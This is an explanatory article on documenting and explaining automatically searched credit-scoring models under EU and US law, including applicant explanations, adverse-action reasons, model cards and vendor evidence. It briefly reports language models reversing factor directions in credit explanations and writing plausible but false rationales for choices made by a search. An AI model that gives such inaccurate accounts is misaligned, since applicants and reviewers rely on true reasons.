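Annex IV of the EU AI Act has no separate item for rejected candidate models. A lender could describe its whole search in one sentence under "development steps", but it would then have little evidence to support its rationale for the model it chose. The technical documentation should therefore include a summary of the search record, with the number of candidates and the margin by which the chosen model beat the next best.

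Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use. For each loan decision, the lender might log the time, the model version, the applicant's data, the predicted risk, the cutoff and any change by a loan officer. The 80 candidates don't belong in this log, because they are part of how the lender built the model.

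The model version links the usage log to the search record. If an applicant complains about a decision made in March, the usage log might show that version 4 made it, and the search record for version 4 shows where that model came from. If the log lists only "current model" and the lender has retrained since March, nobody can tell which search record to open.

These duties don't apply to credit models yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has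 been published*.

Cuatrecasas, also a law firm, adds that a significant change to a system's design after the date triggers the full requirements. This could apply to a lender that reruns its search every few months, since one search may return boosted trees and the next a two-layer stack. Such a lender would be wise to prepare the documentation before the deadline, even for a model it already uses.

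### What an applicant in the EU can demand

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score, but the score indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

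The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the score she received differed from the one used, the agency had to explain the difference. A lender that explains its ensemble with a chart of another model's attributions risks a similar mismatch between what it discloses and what it used.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. It ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it, and that a model's complexity doesn't excuse the failure to give an understandable explanation.

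The lender can use the pipeline to find how much lower an applicant's debts would have to be for approval. Suppose an applicant owes $20,000 and has a predicted risk of 30%, and the lender rejects anyone above 20%. The software lowers the debt in small steps, each time recomputing any constructed features, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and rerunning the model. If the risk falls to 20% at $12,000, the lender could write: "We would have approved your application if your debts had been $12,000 or less and everything else had been the same."

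The lender should also test debts below $12,000 before sending that sentence. Boosted trees might approve the applicant at $12,000 and reject them at $11,000, unless the search forced debt to affect the prediction in only one direction. The sentence describes the model that made the decision, so the lender shouldn't present it as a promise about the next application.

The explanation can leave out the other 79 candidate models, but some design choices do matter to the applicant. The ruling requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. If an applicant left the income field blank and the pipeline inserted $48,000, the company should state this in the explanation.

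An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to be able to check the explanation. For that, the agency would have to disclose much more, including its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list could contain other people's data, and the formula could be a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that in such cases the company must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

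### The reasons US lenders must give

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

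The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. According to the comment, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A notice that only names factors can't get a factor's direction wrong, as the language model's credit summary did, but it also tells the applicant less than the sentence about the $12,000 debt.

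The comment describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons in scoring systems that give points for each factor. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the reasons are the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. The first method uses the average among people who scored at or just above the minimum for approval, and the second uses the average among all applicants. Under the first method, if an applicant gets 20 points for debt where barely approved people average 35, and 30 points for income where they average 32, debt comes first.

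For a model that only adds up points, Shapley values give exactly the same result. If factor $i$ contributes $s_i(x_i)$ points for the applicant, and $B$ is the comparison group, then:

$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} s_i(b_i)$$

In the example, debt's Shapley value is 20 − 35 = −15 and income's is −2. In a stacked ensemble, the effect of debt may depend on income, so debt has no separate points and the lender can't apply the comment's methods directly. The comment accepts any other method with "substantially similar" results. Shapley values computed against barely approved applicants seem a natural choice, since they match the first method's results wherever both apply. But the comment doesn't mention them, so the lender should record why it chose this method and which applicants it used for comparison.

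Standard wording can also misstate the reason for a denial even when the lender has identified the right input. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons for denying credit, but a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references" even if the form says "insufficient credit references", according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. Software that matches every column to the closest reason on a standard list could break this rule. The lender needs a person to word the reason for each input, including inputs the pipeline constructed.

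The US CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a denial. The bureau withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with a later circular on the sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons remains in force because it comes from the regulation.

Regulation B has changed too, but mainly in its rules on discrimination. Amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, and the requirement to give reasons isn't among them. On October 29, two organizations sued over the amendments, according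 to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Some states require more. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Showing a customer all the data is much easier with a model that has five inputs than with one that has 200, so the lender could count this as another advantage of a simpler model.

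### Bank guidance on model risk

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends that banks assess and document a model's design, including the key modeling choices, assumptions and data selection. If evaluating a model's theoretical basis isn't practical, banks may instead measure its interpretability or compare it with other models. The record of an automated pipeline's search already contains many comparisons between models.

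The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent and have enough influence to get the model changed. An AutoML leaderboard can't provide that, because all its models use the same data and measure of success. If the data contains a leaked column, all the scores will look better than they should.

Regulators won't criticize banks for ignoring the guidance, but they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. If a language-model agent writes the code for a set of boosted trees, the guidance appears to cover the trees, which are an ordinary statistical model, but not the agent that designed them. A bank that follows the guidance would document the finished model but might keep no record of the agent's prompts. The guidance does say that a bank's general risk management should determine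 the controls for tools it doesn't cover.

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US administration's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and has a section on documentation and auditability. However, it sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

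Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the OCC's AI guidance for banks for not addressing models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every unfavorable credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for these decisions, but an audit would also check that the reasons are true.

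### Model cards, datasheets and generated reports

Researchers have proposed several standard documents that a lender could use as templates. The model card, introduced by Google researchers in 2018, briefly describes a model's intended uses, training and test data, performance for different groups, and limitations. A datasheet documents a dataset through questions about why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and who maintains it. IBM's FactSheets cover a complete AI service and are modeled on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard.

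A FactSheet suits a stacked ensemble best of the three because the lender's decisions come from the whole pipeline. A loan officer would learn very little from separate cards for 60 fitted models. A datasheet is still useful for the loan table, especially for recording why some values are missing.

All three proposals are written for models designed by a person. When an automated search produced the model, the lender should add fields for the search space, the number of candidates, the score that the search optimized, the difference in score between the best and second-best candidates, and how much the explanations differ among the near-best models.

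Some AutoML products generate reports automatically. H2O's Driverless AI, for example, can produce an editable document that describes the data, the validation method, the constructed features and the final model. Such a report is reliable where the software copies values from its own log. It can't include steps taken outside the software, such as an analyst dropping the postcode column before the search.

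A language model can turn the same log into readable prose and fill in the fields that the software left blank, but the result may contain errors. Language models that explained credit decisions sometimes reversed the direction of a factor's effect even when they were given the correct answer. The error rate may be different for writing model cards, which is a different task.

The lender can reduce the risk by using a fixed template to copy every number from the search record, and letting the language model write only the surrounding text. The lender should leave the rationale blank until a person has considered it, so that the gap is obvious and a plausible sentence doesn't give the impression that somebody has already thought about the question.

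### One entry, from automatic to reviewed

The choice of the median for missing incomes shows how much work a good entry takes. From the log, the software could write:

> Missing incomes: median. Selected for the highest validation accuracy (0.880; next best method 0.878).

This is true but offers no justification. A language model might improve it to:

> We chose the median because it is robust to the extreme values that are common in income data.

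The median is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean, but nobody chose it for that reason. The first version is more honest, because if the pipeline had selected the mean, the language model could have written an equally plausible sentence about the mean.

To write a better one, the lender's analyst retrains candidate 17 with a single change. The alternative version gives the model an extra column that marks incomes as missing. Both versions then predict the same 8,000 held-out loans, of which 480 have no recorded income. The results are invented:

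| Loans | Only the median version is wrong | Only the alternative is wrong | Net gain from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income missing (480) | 24 | 16 | −8 |
| Income recorded (7,520) | 88 | 112 | +24 |
| All (8,000) | 112 | 128 | +16 |

The gain of 0.002 amounts to 16 loans (95% confidence interval −14 to 46), so it could easily be chance. The two versions disagree about 240 loans, or 3% of the total. A choice that hardly affects accuracy can therefore change who gets a loan, though retraining with a new random seed might also change some of these decisions.

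The whole gain comes from loans with a recorded income, which the method can affect only indirectly, by changing the trees that the software builds. On loans with a missing income, the median did slightly worse, although the difference of eight loans out of 480 could also be due to chance.

The analyst then asks the loan officers why incomes are missing and learns that most of these applicants are self-employed people who applied by phone. With the alternative, the lender would have to disclose the new column if it were a principal reason for the model's prediction. But according to the CFPB's comment, a lender that has enough data to decide without the missing information can't give that missing information as its reason for a rejection. The median avoids this legal problem but treats people who earn $20,000 and $200,000 as if they all earned $48,000.

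The lender can avoid both problems by asking applicants for the missing income before it makes a decision. The search could not have found this solution, because its search space contained only ways to process the data. The finished entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Median ($48,000) for missing incomes |
| How selected | By automated search, for validation accuracy alone |
| Alternatives | Extra column for missing incomes (accuracy 0.878); asking the applicant (not in the search space) |
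| Uncertainty | Gain of 16 loans in 8,000, 95% interval −14 to 46; the versions disagree about 240 loans |
| Domain check | Most missing incomes belong to self-employed people who applied by phone; the median version made eight more errors in this group, possibly by chance |
| Decision | Keep the median for past loans; ask new applicants for their income before scoring them |
| Next review | At the next retraining, or if more than 1% of new applications still have no income |
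| Approved by | R. Novak, head of credit risk, December 2, 2026 |

The entry gives reasons to think that using the median will do little harm once new applicants supply their incomes, though it doesn't claim that the median is the best method. It also names the person to ask if the choice does more harm than expected.

Nobody could do this for every setting in a pipeline, and Annex IV covers only the "key" choices. The lender could replace each choice with its closest competitor, count how many decisions change, and review the choices that change the most decisions. It should also review any step that alters or invents information about a person, however few decisions it affects. Minor settings, such as whether the model has 300 trees or 310, can stay in the log.

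### Whether a later justification is only a rationalization

R. Novak had no part in choosing the median. A reader could object that the approval is a rationalization, a respectable reason attached to a decision that a machine had already made for a different reason. The objection has force because people, like language models, can find reasons for almost anything. If a reviewer would have approved whatever the search returned, the written reason is no evidence that the choice was good.

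The usual reply is that review makes someone answerable for the choice. An automated search can't justify a choice to a regulator, reconsider it or face consequences for it. By signing the entry, Novak becomes responsible for defending the choice and so has a motive to look for problems first. Human designers often work in a similar order, trying a method out of habit and only later establishing that it is sound. The evidence for its soundness doesn't depend on how they found it.

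This reply works only if the reviewer can reject the search's choice. In the example, the review led the lender to change how it handles applications, so it did more than add a reason to that choice. If a lender's reviewers approved all of 200 entries, their signatures would be much weaker evidence of real review. The lender can test its reviewers by hiding which option won and asking which they would accept, or by including a few faulty choices among the real ones. The entry should also keep "how selected" separate from "decision", so that nobody mistakes the later reason for the original one.

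The reply fails completely for explanations of individual decisions. A lender may justify the median with reasons that played no part in the search, because the question is whether to keep using it. But a rejected applicant is owed the reasons that produced the rejection. The EU court required the principles "actually applied", and the US comment requires the factors "actually considered or scored". If the model rejected someone because of their debt, a loan officer can't later cite a short employment history instead, even if that would also have been a good reason.

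### When the vendor and the lender each hold half the evidence

Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the company that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing. If the vendor updates the model, it may be impossible to determine which version produced a contested decision.

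When a lender uses a commercial AutoML service, the vendor knows why its presets include a certain neural network, which methods the search could try and what changed in the last update. The lender knows where its data came from, why some incomes are missing, what cutoff it uses and when a loan officer overruled the model. Both must contribute to the entry on filling in missing incomes with the median, because the vendor has the list of alternatives and the lender has to do the domain check.

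The law doesn't let a lender leave documentation and explanation to its vendor. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the provider to describe how it used or modified third-party tools. The US bank guidance recommends that a bank understand a vendor model's design, validate it and document its own adjustments, even though the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects someone partly because of a purchased credit score must give its own specific reasons, not just repeat the factors that lowered the score.

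The vendor may also have duties. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court found that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq. In the Austrian case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the credit agency had to explain the assessment. A vendor that only supplies software and never scores applicants may not have the same duties.

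Lenders should settle access to the evidence before signing a contract. At a minimum, the vendor should put a permanent version number on every prediction, export the search record in a form the lender can read without the vendor's software, keep old versions available for as long as applicants can challenge decisions, and give notice of updates. If the vendor considers some of this secret, the contract can provide for inspection by an independent auditor and disclosure to a regulator or court.

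The two companies can test the arrangement by picking ten past rejections at random and trying to reconstruct them. The lender supplies the logged application and cutoff, and the vendor loads the logged version of the model. Together they should be able to reproduce the predicted risk, recompute the main reasons for the rejection and compare them with the notice the applicant received. If they can't reconstruct some of the rejections, they should find out what was missing while both still have their records.
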